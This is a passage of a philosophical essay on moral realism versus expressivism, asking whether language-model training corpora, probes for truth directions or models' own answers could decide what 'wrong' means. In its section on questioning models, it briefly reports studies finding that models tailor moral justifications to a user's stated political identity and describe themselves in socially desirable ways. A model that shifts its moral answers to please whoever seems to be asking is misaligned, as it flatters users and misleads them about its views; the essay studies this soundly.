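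- A representationalist thinks that "wrong" means *wrong* because it represents things as wrong.
- An expressivist thinks that "wrong" means *wrong* because it expresses disapproval, and that it represents things as wrong because it means *wrong*.

Some representationalists don't use the word "represent". Boyd, for instance, explains what "good" refers to in terms of the natural properties that regulate its use. To count such theories as representationalist, Simpson said in his first paper that expressivists must explain moral meaning without using representation or anything it might plausibly reduce to.

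### Tracking the environment and having a place in inference

Huw Price's distinction between two kinds of representation seems to offer a neater test. A word e-represents if its function is to vary with something in the environment, as a fuel gauge's needle varies with the fuel in the tank. A word i-represents if it has a role in inference that lets people make assertions with it. "Table" does both. Quentin can say that "wrong" only i-represents, because people assert, deny and argue from sentences that contain it, but its function isn't to detect anything. Ruth would then think that it does both.

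Christine Tiefensee doubts that this separates them. She argues that for "good" to e-represent, goodness would have to cause people's reports of it. Non-naturalist realists think moral properties are distinct from natural ones and have no causal powers, so they will deny that goodness causes these reports. Many other realists will also deny it if the idea is that people perceive goodness through a special moral sense.

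On a weaker reading of the requirement, wrongness could be nothing over and above a natural property such as causing pain, and it would cause people's reports because pain does. Many realists could accept this, but so could Quentin. He may hold, as a moral view, that what is wrong with an act is the pain it causes, and he knows that pain makes people complain. Tiefensee concludes that the test either excludes some realists or includes Quentin.

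Simpson agrees that e-representation can't mark the difference. He adds that even if our use of "wrong" did track wrongness, as e-representation requires, it wouldn't follow that "wrong" means what it does because of that tracking.

He uses the same point to defend Michael Williams, who explains what a word means by how people use it. Williams's explanations have three parts: which inferences the word allows, when a competent speaker may apply it, and what it is for. For "red", the first part includes the inference from "x is scarlet" to "x is red", and the second is that people apply the word to things that are clearly red. Tiefensee points out that an expressivist can agree with a realist that people use "good" to keep track of goodness. Quentin, for example, thinks some people are good judges of right and wrong, and that they would have judged differently if the moral truth had been different.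 Simpson replies that Quentin can accept all this but leave it out of his explanation of what "wrong" means. People have to understand the word before they can be good judges, so judging well is not how they come to understand it.

Chrisman's own solution sets representation aside and looks at the kind of reasoning moral claims belong to. He says realists place them in theoretical reasoning, which leads to knowledge about the world, while expressivists place them in practical reasoning, which leads to knowledge of how to act. Tiefensee replies that a minimalist can count the fact that cruelty is wrong as part of the world, and so can call moral knowledge theoretical. Simpson again suggests adding "because": moral claims mean what they do because of their practical role, even if they have a theoretical role too. But Dreier objects that this distinction has little to do with expressivism in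 particular. That seems fair, since Ruth also reasons from "Cruelty is wrong" to what she should do.

### Mentioning what the word is about

Simpson (2020), in *Creeping Minimalism and Subject Matter*, criticizes his own earlier test. The test relied on a list, "representation, belief, description, and so on", without saying what belonged on it. It also relied on the idea of reduction. A philosopher might not believe in reference, or think it reduces to anything, but become convinced that "wrong" gets its meaning by causally tracking wrongness. She would clearly not be an expressivist, but she wouldn't regard tracking as a reduction of anything.

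His new test is whether the explanation mentions what the word is about. Ruth might say that "wrong" refers to wrongness, that something's being wrong typically causes people to use the word, or that the concept has the function of tracking wrongness. All three explanations mention wrongness. Quentin says that "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing, without mentioning wrongness. An error theorist can mention wrongness too, because in this sense mentioning something doesn't imply that it exists.

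The test also applies to disputes outside ethics. The examples in the table adapt Simpson's.

| What someone believes | An explanation that leaves out the subject matter | An explanation that brings it in |
|---|---|---|
| Rain causes floods | They expect a flood when it rains | They believe that rain raises the chance of a flood |
| If it rains, the match will stop | They are disposed to conclude that the match will stop on learning that it is raining | They believe that either it won't rain or the match will stop |
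| The probability of heads is one half | They are disposed to bet on heads at even odds | They believe that in an endless series of tosses, the frequency of heads would tend towards one half |
| Cruelty is wrong | They disapprove of cruelty | They represent cruelty as wrong |

Causation, probability and wrongness don't appear in any of the explanations in the middle column. They are also absent from some of those on the right, but those explanations give truth conditions for the belief in other terms. Simpson treats reductive realists the same way. Someone who says that "good" tracks the maximising of pleasure doesn't mention goodness by name, but she thinks that goodness is the maximising of pleasure.

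Michael Ridge's hybrid theory holds, roughly, that to judge something good is to accept a norm and to believe that the thing has a property the norm concerns. This explanation contains a belief, so a test that bans beliefs would class Ridge with Ruth. Simpson's new test doesn't, because the belief isn't about goodness or anything Ridge identifies with goodness.

Critics have objected that some expressivists may not want to describe moral attitudes without using moral words. Suppose Quentin holds that thinking cruelty wrong is unlike ordinary disapproval. He says this attitude moves people as desires do, but we can identify it only as thinking something wrong. He would still call himself an expressivist, but he has used "wrong" in his explanation. Simpson can't easily reply that the word only helps to name the attitude, because he counts "represents stealing as wrong" as mentioning wrongness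 even if nothing is wrong.

### Whether minimalism spreads to "represents" and "explains"

These solutions all allow moral language to represent things in the minimal sense. But minimalism about representation also limits what representation can explain. On this view, "brown" represents things as brown simply because it means *brown*, so we can't explain its meaning by what it represents. David Taylor and Camil Golub both pointed out that this is true of every subject, not only morality. If expressivism about a subject is the view that representation doesn't explain what people say about it, then Quentin has to be an expressivist about brown cats.

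He would then lose the contrast between moral talk and ordinary description that made his view interesting. Dreier similarly argues that someone can surely think truth and representation are thin notions and still be a robust realist about mass. Price welcomes the idea that expressivism applies everywhere, while Taylor thinks this result counts against minimalism.

Simpson answers that minimalism doesn't apply to everything that might explain meaning. It applies to representation because anything that means *brown* trivially represents things as brown. But it isn't trivial that people's uses of "brown" track brown things, since that depends on how their eyes and habits work. So Quentin can explain the meaning of "brown" by tracking and the meaning of "wrong" by disapproval, as long as he doesn't also claim that representation *is* tracking.

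Golub argues in *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism* that this leads to a dilemma. If realists explain moral meaning by representation in general, a minimalist can't be a realist about anything. If they explain it by tracking, some well-known realists don't count as realists. David Enoch, for example, thinks moral facts cause nothing. Frank Jackson is a naturalist but thinks that an idealised version of our ordinary moral theory, rather than a causal relation, fixes what moral words are about. Golub considers counting as a realist anyone who accepts either kind of explanation, but the first kind would still conflict with minimalism. He concludes that minimalist expressivists should think of their view as compatible with genuine realism.

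On Simpson's subject-matter test, Enoch could count as a representationalist by saying, for example, that people are directly acquainted with goodness. Simpson admits that a minimalist might be unable to accept any such explanation, but he doesn't think every metaethical theory has to be compatible with minimalism. Golub wants a definition of realism that a minimalist could accept about tables while remaining a quasi-realist about morality. Their disagreement resembles the difference between Akhlaghi's two problems, one of which assumes that minimalism is true and the other only that quasi-realists believe it.

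Simpson's more modest aim seems to be enough for deciding whether Ruth or Quentin is right about "wrong". Ruth isn't a minimalist. The answer depends on whether her explanation is correct, and it could be correct even if Quentin couldn't adopt it without giving up his other views.

Shang Lu (2026) raises a more radical objection in *The Failures of Mainstream Solutions to the Problem of Creeping Minimalism* by extending minimalism to the word "explains". On Lu's definition, one claim explains another, for a person in a context, if it adequately answers that person's question "Why?" The question "Why did Edith say that abortion is wrong?" has many good answers, and both Ruth's and Quentin's will satisfy somebody. Dreier could insist that he wants the most fundamental explanation. But Lu objects that if this means the one that reduces to physics, almost no subject except physics will count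 as realist.

Lu accepts that even a falsehood can explain a falsehood in this sense. In one example, the family dog has died, and the parents tell their child that it has moved to an animal retirement home. The child asks why the dog doesn't want to visit, and her mother says it is happy in its new home. Lu counts that as an explanation because it satisfies the child.

It isn't clear why Quentin should accept such a weak notion of explanation. Minimalists about truth need a stronger one to state their own view. Horwich holds that "Grass is green" is true because grass is green, and that it is a mistake to say that grass is green because the sentence is true. If an explanation were anything that satisfied a questioner, he couldn't rule out the second claim, since it might satisfy somebody. Minimalism about truth was never the view that every philosophical word is thin, so minimalists can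 keep a stronger notion of explanation, though Lu regards any such limit as accepting minimalism only halfway.

Lu also asks why, if Quentin may use a notion he understands but doesn't apply to morality, he couldn't have used robust truth this way from the start, leaving no problem to solve. I think Quentin should reply that he already has a use for tracking, because he thinks people's uses of "cat" track cats. But he doesn't think anything is robustly true, so he can't use robust truth to contrast cats with cruelty.

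### What a word means and why it means it

Derek Baker thinks Dreier was largely right but that the debate has focused on the wrong kind of explanation. Explaining what a word means is different from explaining why it means that. Some philosophers think that "dog" refers to dogs because a chain of causes connects our use of the word to someone's first use of it as a name for dogs. That may explain why the word has its meaning, but a person who says "dog" isn't talking about a chain of causes.

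Baker takes quasi-realists to be making a claim about what moral words mean. If Judith believes that murder is wrong, Quentin thinks he can say completely what she is thinking about by saying that she is thinking disapprovingly about murder. He can also say that she is thinking about wrongness, but he doesn't have to. He could explain moral discussion to visiting aliens by telling them that people were discussing what to do and how to feel.

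This gives a better account of error theorists. They can explain why "wrong" means what it does without giving wrongness any role, because they don't think wrongness exists. But they can't say what the word means without mentioning wrongness, because they think people who call actions wrong are mistakenly attributing wrongness to them.

It also helps with Ralph Wedgwood, a realist who explains moral concepts by their role in reasoning. On his account, a thought is about one thing's being better than another if it commits the thinker to preferring the first. Dreier worried that his test would class Wedgwood with Gibbard. Simpson thinks this probably needn't matter, since Wedgwood appeals to *correct* preferences and so brings in a normative notion anyway. Baker answers that Wedgwood can remain a realist by denying that his account is a complete account of what the person is thinking. Someone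 who thinks cats are better than dogs is committed to preferring cats, but Wedgwood can insist that she is also thinking about the relation *better than*, and that a complete account must mention it.

Quentin will say that "Judith is thinking about murder disapprovingly" completely explains what Judith thinks, while Ruth will say that it leaves out the most important part. Quentin also has to completely explain longer sentences, such as "If murder is wrong, then helping a murderer is wrong", so Baker's proposal needs an answer to the Frege–Geach problem. If expressivists don't have one, Quentin can't meet the commitment that is supposed to distinguish his view.

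### Different lines for different purposes

Dreier's tolerant attitude in *The real and the quasi-real* lets us use different lines for different purposes. Someone interested in what exists might put error theorists on Quentin's side, because neither they nor Quentin need moral properties to explain moral thought. Someone interested in what moral words mean would put them on Ruth's side, as Simpson does. The realists Akhlaghi has in mind would say both lines are in the wrong place.

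Quentin and Ruth can agree about what Edith said, whether we adopt Dreier's test, Simpson's or Baker's. A newspaper could print the same report of her words, her reasons and how angry she was, whether Quentin or Ruth had filled in the blank correctly.

The blank would also have a different answer in each of Streumer's two communities, although both could produce the same books. A record of usage can be evidence for an explanation that it doesn't contain, but it supports one explanation over another only if the record would probably have been different under the other.

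## From the same usage to the same trained network

Suppose Ruth and Quentin agree to settle their disagreement about what "wrong" means by looking at how people use English. They collect a vast corpus of English writing and ask whether it is more probable if Ruth is right or if Quentin is. If it is equally probable either way, the corpus isn't evidence for one view over the other, and neither is a network trained on it.

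This reasoning needs only elementary probability. Nobody seems to have published it as a result about realism and expressivism, although linguists have proved something similar about meaning in general.

### The likelihood argument

Ruth's theory here is only her claim about meaning, which error theorists share: moral words mean what they do because they represent something. Bayes' theorem says how the text should change the odds between her theory and Quentin's:

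P(Ruth is right | text) / P(Quentin is right | text) = [P(Ruth is right) / P(Quentin is right)] × [P(text | Ruth is right) / P(text | Quentin is right)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, someone who starts out thinking Ruth is three times as likely to be right as Quentin should still think so after reading the whole corpus.

A network assigns each document x a probability q(x), and training adjusts the network to make the average of −log q(x) as small as possible. For a very large corpus, that average is close to H(p) + KL(p, q). Here p is the distribution that the documents come from, H(p) is its entropy, which training can't change, and KL(p, q) measures how far the network's distribution is from p. So the best the network can do is match p, and the people who wrote the documents affect the objective only through p.

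The whole argument then runs as follows:

1. Ruth's theory and Quentin's give every possible text the same probability.
2. So the likelihood ratio for the corpus is 1.
3. Given the corpus, the trained network depends only on its design and on chance, such as the random numbers that set its initial parameters. Neither has anything to do with which theory is right.
4. So the likelihood ratio for the network is 1 too, whatever researchers measure inside it.

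Networks with the same outputs can differ inside. For example, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that whether a truth direction appears in a very small network can depend on whether the network has a normalisation layer, which rescales its activations. But that difference comes from the network's design, not from what the writers of its training text had in mind.

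Post-training adds human raters' preferences to the training data. These preferences are further evidence of what people accept and reject, so the argument works only if they too are equally probable under both theories.

The first premise is the weak point. Quasi-realists try to show that expressivism permits ordinary realist talk, but this doesn't show that such talk is equally probable on both theories. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time can both land heads ten times in a row, but the biased coin is more than 350 times as likely to do so in ten tosses.

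Ruth could say that if "wrong" ascribes a property, it is no surprise that people use it as an adjective and talk about moral truth, whereas people who only wanted to express attitudes might have made do with something like "boo". Quentin would reply that people need to reason about their attitudes, and that adjectives let them do it. He might add that we expect someone who calls stealing wrong to be reluctant to steal, and that his theory makes this less surprising than hers does. These considerations may well move the ratio away from 1, but philosophers were weighing them long before language models existed, and they are no stronger because a network has learned the same grammar from the same speakers.

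### How nearly equal the probabilities must be

Corpora are so large that even a slight difference in probability could matter. Suppose that in one document in 10,000 the writer admits to having done something wrong, and then either expresses guilt or says that they don't mind. Suppose also that the probability of guilt is 0.6 if Quentin is right and 0.5 if Ruth is, and that the theories agree about everything else. If Quentin is right, each of these documents will on average shift the logarithm of the odds towards him by

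0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

To get from even odds to 20 to 1, Quentin needs ln 20, or about 3, nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). That takes about 150 telling documents, which he should find among 1.5 million documents of all kinds. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) note in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* that language models train on trillions of tokens. If a document averages a thousand tokens, a trillion tokens contain a billion documents, and Quentin needs less than 0.2% of them.

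With only 150 telling documents, there is roughly a one in ten chance that the count will favour Ruth by bad luck, even though he is right. With 1,500, that chance is negligible.

The number of documents required grows with the inverse square of the difference:

| Probability of guilt on the two theories | Nats per telling document | Telling documents for odds of 20 to 1 | Documents of all kinds |
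|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.020 | 150 | 1.5 million |
| 0.51 and 0.5 | 0.0002 | 15,000 | 150 million |
| 0.501 and 0.5 | 0.000002 | 1.5 million | 15 billion |

These figures are for independent documents, and the real numbers would be higher because people copy one another. Even so, a difference of one percentage point, which no reader would notice, could be enough to decide the matter. The likelihood argument therefore requires both that Quentin can say every sentence Ruth tries on him and that people would say those sentences equally often whether Ruth or Quentin is right.

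A network might not learn such a small difference even if it exists. If the true rate of guilt is 0.6 and the network estimates 0.55, it loses about 0.005 nats on each telling document, or half a millionth of a nat per document overall, so training puts very little pressure on it to improve its estimate. Ruth and Quentin would do better to count the confessions themselves. The network could still help them think of things to count, since nobody can read a trillion tokens, but it can't contain more evidence about their dispute than the corpus does.

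### Learning meaning from text alone

Some people doubt that a network can learn any meanings from text, let alone why words have them. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable carrying a conversation between two people. The octopus may learn which words tend to follow which, but it has never seen anything on land. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Bender and Koller take meaning to be the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions behind them, and argue that nobody can learn that relation from the expressions alone.

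In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) replaced the octopus with a learner that can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. In some languages, such as simple arithmetic, an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. The learner can then go through all possible strings in order and represent each expression by the first string with the same value. "2+6" and "8" get the same representation, so the learner reproduces which expressions are equal without being told what a number is.

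The same paper describes a family of programming languages where this fails. Each language has its own secret number, and its programs check whether other numbers are smaller than it. Suppose the learner has asked about every number up to 1,000, and each was smaller than the secret one. The secret number might be 1,001 or infinite, and the same programs would have different meanings in each case. However many questions the learner asks, some languages that fit all the answers will still differ in meaning.

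A learner could find out whether 1,001 was the secret number by asking about it, but if Ruth's and Quentin's theories really give every text the same probability, no further text would let a learner tell the two theories apart.

Later results are more favourable to learning from text. People who have said "I have two cats" are unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which tells the listener nothing new. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, built a theory on this observation. They called their imaginary speakers Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice, because these speakers try to be informative and brief. They proved that if Gricean speakers wrote the corpus and one sentence x entails another, y, then

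p(x, then y) / p(x, then end) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then end)

Roughly, saying y after x is then as redundant as saying y twice. The equation can also serve as an imperfect test for entailment. They noted in an erratum that it may also hold for rare pairs in which y nearly contradicts x. A perfect predictor of this corpus would therefore contain strong evidence that having two cats entails having a cat, even without any experience of cats.

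Estimating the probabilities from raw counts would be hopeless for most sentences. The paper estimates that four-word sentences would need a sample of about 10^10 sentences, but ten-word sentences would need about 10^17, or ten million times the training data of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. A network can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but a low average error doesn't guarantee good estimates for rare texts, such as those in which someone says the same thing twice in a row. Networks do learn some rare meanings, though. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reports that models with more than about 400 million parameters, which is small by current standards, mostly interpret a rare family of constructions correctly. Smaller models have learned the form of these constructions but fail completely on their meaning.

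The 2022 paper also contains the published result closest to the likelihood argument, a theorem that makes no assumptions about how speakers behave. By this theorem, a semantic relation such as entailment can be recovered from the probabilities of texts if and only if any two candidate semantics that disagree about that relation give some text different probabilities. Merrill and colleagues think it is uncontroversial that meaning influences what people say, and conclude that an ideal language model fully encodes all semantic relations.

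The theorem doesn't imply that an ideal model encodes whether Ruth or Quentin is right. It is about relations between sentences, and if Gibbard's logic works, realists and expressivists agree about which moral sentences entail which, though they disagree about why the sentences have the meanings that produce those entailments.

Gibbard's pairs of worlds and plans show that the agreement could be exact. In the Gricean model, a possible world represents everything the speaker believes, and each sentence rules out some worlds. The equations depend only on which possibilities each sentence rules out, so we can replace the worlds with Gibbard's pairs without changing the equations. Quentin will say that the second member of a pair is a plan, while Ruth can follow Dreier's suggestion and treat it as a view about which acts are really wrong. Every text has the same probability on both readings,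 so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

This toy model shows that the first premise of the likelihood argument is at least coherent. Applying it to real people would require showing that nothing else that affects their writing, such as boredom or a wish to impress or deceive, depends on which reading is correct.

### Assumptions about speakers

The figures 0.6 and 0.5 for guilty confessions were invented. To predict real ones, Ruth and Quentin need further assumptions about how often thieves write memoirs, how honest they are and how many of them lack a conscience, because a theory of what "wrong" means doesn't determine any of these.

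They can also change these assumptions afterwards. Suppose 55% of the confessions express guilt. Quentin may decide that more writers than he thought use "wrong" to mean only what other people disapprove of. Ruth may decide that more people than she thought care about doing what they believe is right. Both then predict 55%, and the ratio returns to 1.

The entailment test ran into this problem when Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried it on real language models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, using pairs of sentences that people had already labelled for entailment. The test detected entailment better than chance, but on most of the data the pattern was the reverse of what the test predicts, with sentences *more* probable after sentences that entailed them.

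The researchers then found that people repeat themselves in writing much more than Gricean speakers would. One reviewer complained that a beer had come with a lemon in it, then added that it was a lemon and not an orange. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them. The researchers estimated that a Gricean speaker would produce such a sentence at most about once in 100,000 sentences.

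They responded by changing their assumptions about speakers. First they supposed that people repeat things in case the listener has missed them, but a test adjusted for this still gave reversed results. Then they supposed that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, so people often state a conclusion that already follows. This might explain the reversal, but not why the original test did better with "and", "or" and numbers.

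Nobody doubted that having two cats entails having a cat. The researchers had labels that didn't depend on the test, so when the test failed they could blame their model of speakers. Ruth and Quentin, by contrast, have no collection of languages labelled "realist" and "expressivist" on which to check their assumptions, so when a prediction fails they can't tell whether the theory of meaning or the theory of speakers is wrong.

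If a theory's assumptions can be changed to fit any figure, the observed figure supports it less than it would support a theory that had predicted that figure. If psychologists had established enough about guilt to commit Quentin to 0.6 beforehand, and 60% of the confessions were guilty, that would count in his favour. But neither side has made such a prediction.

### What writing leaves out

Quentin may feel that a corpus is the wrong place to look for attitudes. People show disapproval in their voices and faces and in what they do next, and most of that never gets written down.

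Cheng and Cotterell proved a limit on how often anyone can recover a speaker's meaning from an utterance alone. The limit depends on how much uncertainty the utterance leaves about the meaning, which they split into the part that would remain even if the listener knew the context and the part that context would remove. The limit applies to any representation of the utterance, including the activations of a perfect learner trained on unlimited text.

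One of their experiments used about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when it is obvious, so "Have chewing gum?" can mean "Do you have chewing gum?" About a fifth of the lines had a missing pronoun. A simple rule, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85% of the time. Classifiers trained on the activations of six models did little better, and all stayed below the theoretical ceiling of about 93%. Viewers can presumably tell which pronoun is meant because they can see who is talking to whom.

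The theorem is about what a speaker means on a particular occasion, while Ruth and Quentin disagree about why moral words mean anything. But in both cases, processing a text can't add information that the text didn't contain. If their theories differed in their predictions about tone of voice or behaviour but not about writing, a psychologist might be able to decide between them even though a text-trained network couldn't. So the likelihood argument doesn't rule out separating realism from expressivism with other kinds of evidence.

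A good deal of feeling does get into writing. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that people are often emotional when they write about morality online and in the news. When the researchers induced positive emotions in seven models, the models judged actions more acceptable, and negative emotions had the opposite effect. These shifts reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no moral judgements and were larger in less capable models.

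Quentin might take this as a sign that moral judgements are attitudes. But Ruth also knows that angry people judge harshly, and she can say that anger distorts their moral beliefs. Anger can make people quicker to believe that a neighbour stole the lawnmower, and nobody concludes that "He stole the lawnmower" expresses an attitude.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues more generally that models trained on text get their meanings from relations within language, without presupposing anything outside it. It concludes that when a model produces "P is true", this only indicates its commitment to P. Even if that is right about models, it applies to "The cat is brown" as much as to "Cruelty is wrong". Quentin needs a reason to treat moral words differently from words like "brown", and the way a network learns doesn't provide one.

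### Whether moral truths form a system

Moral claims might still be harder for a network to learn than factual ones because of something about morality itself. Queloz (2025) argues for this possibility in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* Truths about geography fit together. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, and a model can use many such connections to fill gaps in its training text and correct mistakes. Pluralists about value think moral truths don't all fit together like this, because values such as honesty and kindness can conflict in ways no theory will remove.

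When someone finds that two of their beliefs about geography conflict, they conclude that at least one is false. But suppose Nora has promised to help her brother move house, and a friend is taken to hospital the same morning. She may think she ought to keep her promise and also that she ought to visit her friend. If she goes to the hospital, she needn't decide that the promise never mattered. She may regret breaking it, apologise and offer to help with the unpacking. Queloz takes such regret as a sign that both claims were true, and concludes that if pluralists are right, a model will have more trouble extending its moral knowledge beyond its training text.

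We could test this by removing some geographical claims and some moral claims from a corpus, training a network on the rest and seeing which of the removed claims it recovers better. Suppose it does much better at geography. Quentin might say that we should expect this if moral judgements are attitudes, since people can easily want two things that they can't both have. Bernard Williams, on whose work Queloz draws, thought that conflicts between obligations resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs.

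However, Queloz also reports Sophie Grace Chappell's point that a realist about values can accept all of this, since there might be many moral facts that no single principle unifies. W. D. Ross, a realist, thought that there were several basic duties, including keeping promises and helping others, and no formula for ranking them. Hare took moral judgements to be prescriptions, but he was also a utilitarian, and utilitarianism is among the most systematic moral theories. Gibbard may even find Nora's conflict harder to describe than Ross does. A hyperplan settles what to do in every situation, so he needs some further way to represent the claim that is outweighed.

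The experiment's result could have other explanations too. Writers disagree about morality more than about the location of Prague, so a network might do worse simply because its evidence was mixed. Queloz also cites a worry that models which fit averages will lose conflicts between values. Researchers have tried to prevent this with Kaleido, a model that lists the values that bear on a situation. Given a lie told to protect a friend's feelings, it can list both honesty and the friend's well-being, and estimate whether each supports or opposes the lie. A network can therefore learn to represent such conflicts when its training data makes them explicit.

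How systematic morality is depends on which moral views are correct, and realists and expressivists can both be pluralists or utilitarians. If a network had difficulty systematising morality, that might be some evidence for Ross against Hare about how many basic duties there are, but it would be hardly any evidence about whether "duty" represents something or expresses a plan.

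## What models say about moral truth, and what probes find

A trillion tokens is too much text for anyone to read, so Ruth and Quentin might prefer to question a model trained on it. They could ask the model whether moral claims are true, or use a probe to test whether its activations separate moral sentences into true and false. If the likelihood argument works, neither method will show which of them is right about the word "wrong". But the argument's first premise is doubtful, so for each finding we can ask whether Ruth and Quentin would have predicted different results.

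### Asking a model whether morality is objective

Whether a model's answer separates Ruth's view from Quentin's depends on the wording of the question. If Ruth asks "Is it true that cruelty is wrong?" or "Would cruelty be wrong even if everyone approved of it?", a model that says yes has agreed with both of them. Psychologists who study whether ordinary people are objectivists often describe two people who disagree about a moral question and ask whether both could be right. Quentin says no, since he thinks Boris is mistaken about cruelty. He can even say yes to "Is morality objective?" if he takes it to mean that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks. To get an answer that he would reject, Ruth has to ask what explains the meaning of "wrong", which means asking the model for a philosophical theory.

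No published study seems to put these questions to current models while varying both the wording and the persona. Researchers usually ask models which acts are wrong, or which principles they follow. For example, *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek seven questions about themselves, on topics like their ethical guidelines and how they process moral questions. It also had them resolve five dilemmas, including the trolley problem, and classified their reasoning as, for instance, consequentialist or deontological. Those categories don't help Ruth, because realists and expressivists alike can be consequentialists or deontologists. The study also warns that models may describe themselves in socially desirable ways. This would bias their answers to metaethical questions too if "Morality is just attitudes"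 sounds worse than "Some things are really wrong".

Models' moral answers also vary with who seems to be asking. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research on psychological tests of models, describes Simmons's finding that models justified their moral judgements in ways that suited a political identity mentioned in the prompt, which Simmons called "moral mimicry". *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another study that found gaps between the abstract principles models endorse and their judgements about particular cases. So even a model that always professed realism might not judge cases as that theory would suggest.

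The closest thing to a metaethical interview may be a test designed for another purpose. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical characters such as Charles Darwin. To check that a model had taken on a character's outlook, they gave it five open-ended prompts, including one that asked for three thoughts on the nature of truth. A second model rated the answers from 0 (generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character). The average was 59 when a prompt described the character and 87 when the researchers trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. Presumably a request for three thoughts on the nature of right and wrong would get equally varied answers.

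A model can give a user a competent defence of realism and then an equally competent defence of expressivism. Its training text very probably includes a good deal of argument on both sides, and it needs some grasp of what Blackburn or one of his realist critics would say to predict the next sentence of their essays. Each defence is therefore evidence about what philosophers have written.

If the user doesn't ask for either, the default Assistant answers, and its developers influence what it says. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe the character and values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic says that by words like "good" and "ethical" it means whatever they ordinarily mean, with whatever metaethical status the correct theory gives them. It thinks this would be simplest if ordinary moral talk refers to something definite, such as an objective moral truth or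 a consensus that human traditions would grow towards. But it allows that ethics may be more complicated, and may, for example, depend on people's stances, be expressive or be systematically confused. Anthropic doesn't try to decide between these possibilities, and says that Claude can try to be good without settling the question first, as people do.

Ruth, Quentin and Mackie could all accept that passage. If Claude tells Ruth that it is unsure whether there are objective moral truths, its answer may be sensible, but it is also what we would expect from a model whose developers trained it to follow this document. A company that wanted its assistant to be a convinced realist could presumably write a different document.

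Ruth and Quentin would both predict that a model without such training usually talks like a realist, because it has learned to talk as people do. If the model called itself an expressivist instead, Ruth could say that it had picked up the view from Blackburn's writing and was mistaken about English, as she thinks Quentin is.

### How a truth direction can form

A probe doesn't require the model to answer anything, so it avoids some of these problems. Researchers can run "Cruelty is wrong" through the network and see which side of the truth direction its activations fall on. But to interpret the result, we need some idea of why a network trained to predict text would have a truth direction.

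Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that it forms because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the earth is flat. A network that can detect that a text is unreliable can therefore predict the rest of it better.

They tested this idea on a toy model. Each training text consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, for example "the capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator picks both at random from a long list. Suppose the network has memorised all the correct pairs and has to predict the second attribute. It has two options:

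- **Ignore the first pair.** The network gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the rest evenly over the list.
- **Check the first pair.** If the first attribute is correct, the network gives the correct second attribute a probability of 1. If the first is wrong, it spreads its probability evenly over the whole list.

Checking lowers the average loss. As the list gets longer, the saving approaches the entropy of ρ:

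H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving equals the uncertainty the network would have about whether the text is reliable if it ignored the first pair. If half the texts are reliable, the saving is one bit per text. If 99% are, a network that ignores the first pair loses about 0.014 bits on each reliable text, because its predictions are slightly too cautious, and about 6.6 bits on each unreliable one, because they are far too confident. The average loss is 0.08 bits per text, which is small but enough to affect training. With 99% reliable texts, the network memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 batches of training, and a truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

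The toy network distinguishes correct pairs from incorrect ones by combining the vector it has stored for the subject with the one it has stored for the attribute. If the two match, parts of them cancel, so the result is shorter than it is for a mismatch. The normalisation layer then rescales the result, which makes the network's next prediction more confident after a correct pair than after an incorrect one.

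Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether real text has the pattern this explanation depends on, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled about 71,000 mentions of events. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled as certainly false. The chance that two mentions in the same article were both false was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected if false mentions were scattered at random.

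I think these figures are weaker support than they look. Labels of this kind normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would contain a "certainly false" event but no false statement. The figures may mainly show that articles about things that didn't happen tend to mention several of them. A more direct experiment suggests that Llama-3-8B has learned that falsehoods occur in groups. The model gave the correct ending of a factual statement less than a quarter as much probability after two false sentences as after two true ones.

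In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that the training text usually pairs with a subject. The network has no access to France, and it would have learned a truth direction in the same way if the generator had usually paired France with Rome. Something similar could happen with moral sentences. A writer who says that slavery was good for the slaves is presumably more likely than other writers to say further things that most people reject, so noticing the first remark would help a network predict the rest. Ruth would say that false moral beliefs tend to go together, and Quentin would say that nasty attitudes do, but both would expect the network to learn the pattern.

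This doesn't explain why moral and factual sentences would share a truth direction. They might share one if people who make widely accepted moral claims also tend to get their facts right, but nobody seems to have measured this. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small networks on English sentences, they used one kind of fact at a time, such as where people work, and left to later research the question of whether a direction learned from one kind carries over to another.

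### Factual probes and moral verdicts

Researchers have directly tested whether probes for factual truth also work on moral statements, and they do, at least on easy cases. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected true and false statements of five types:

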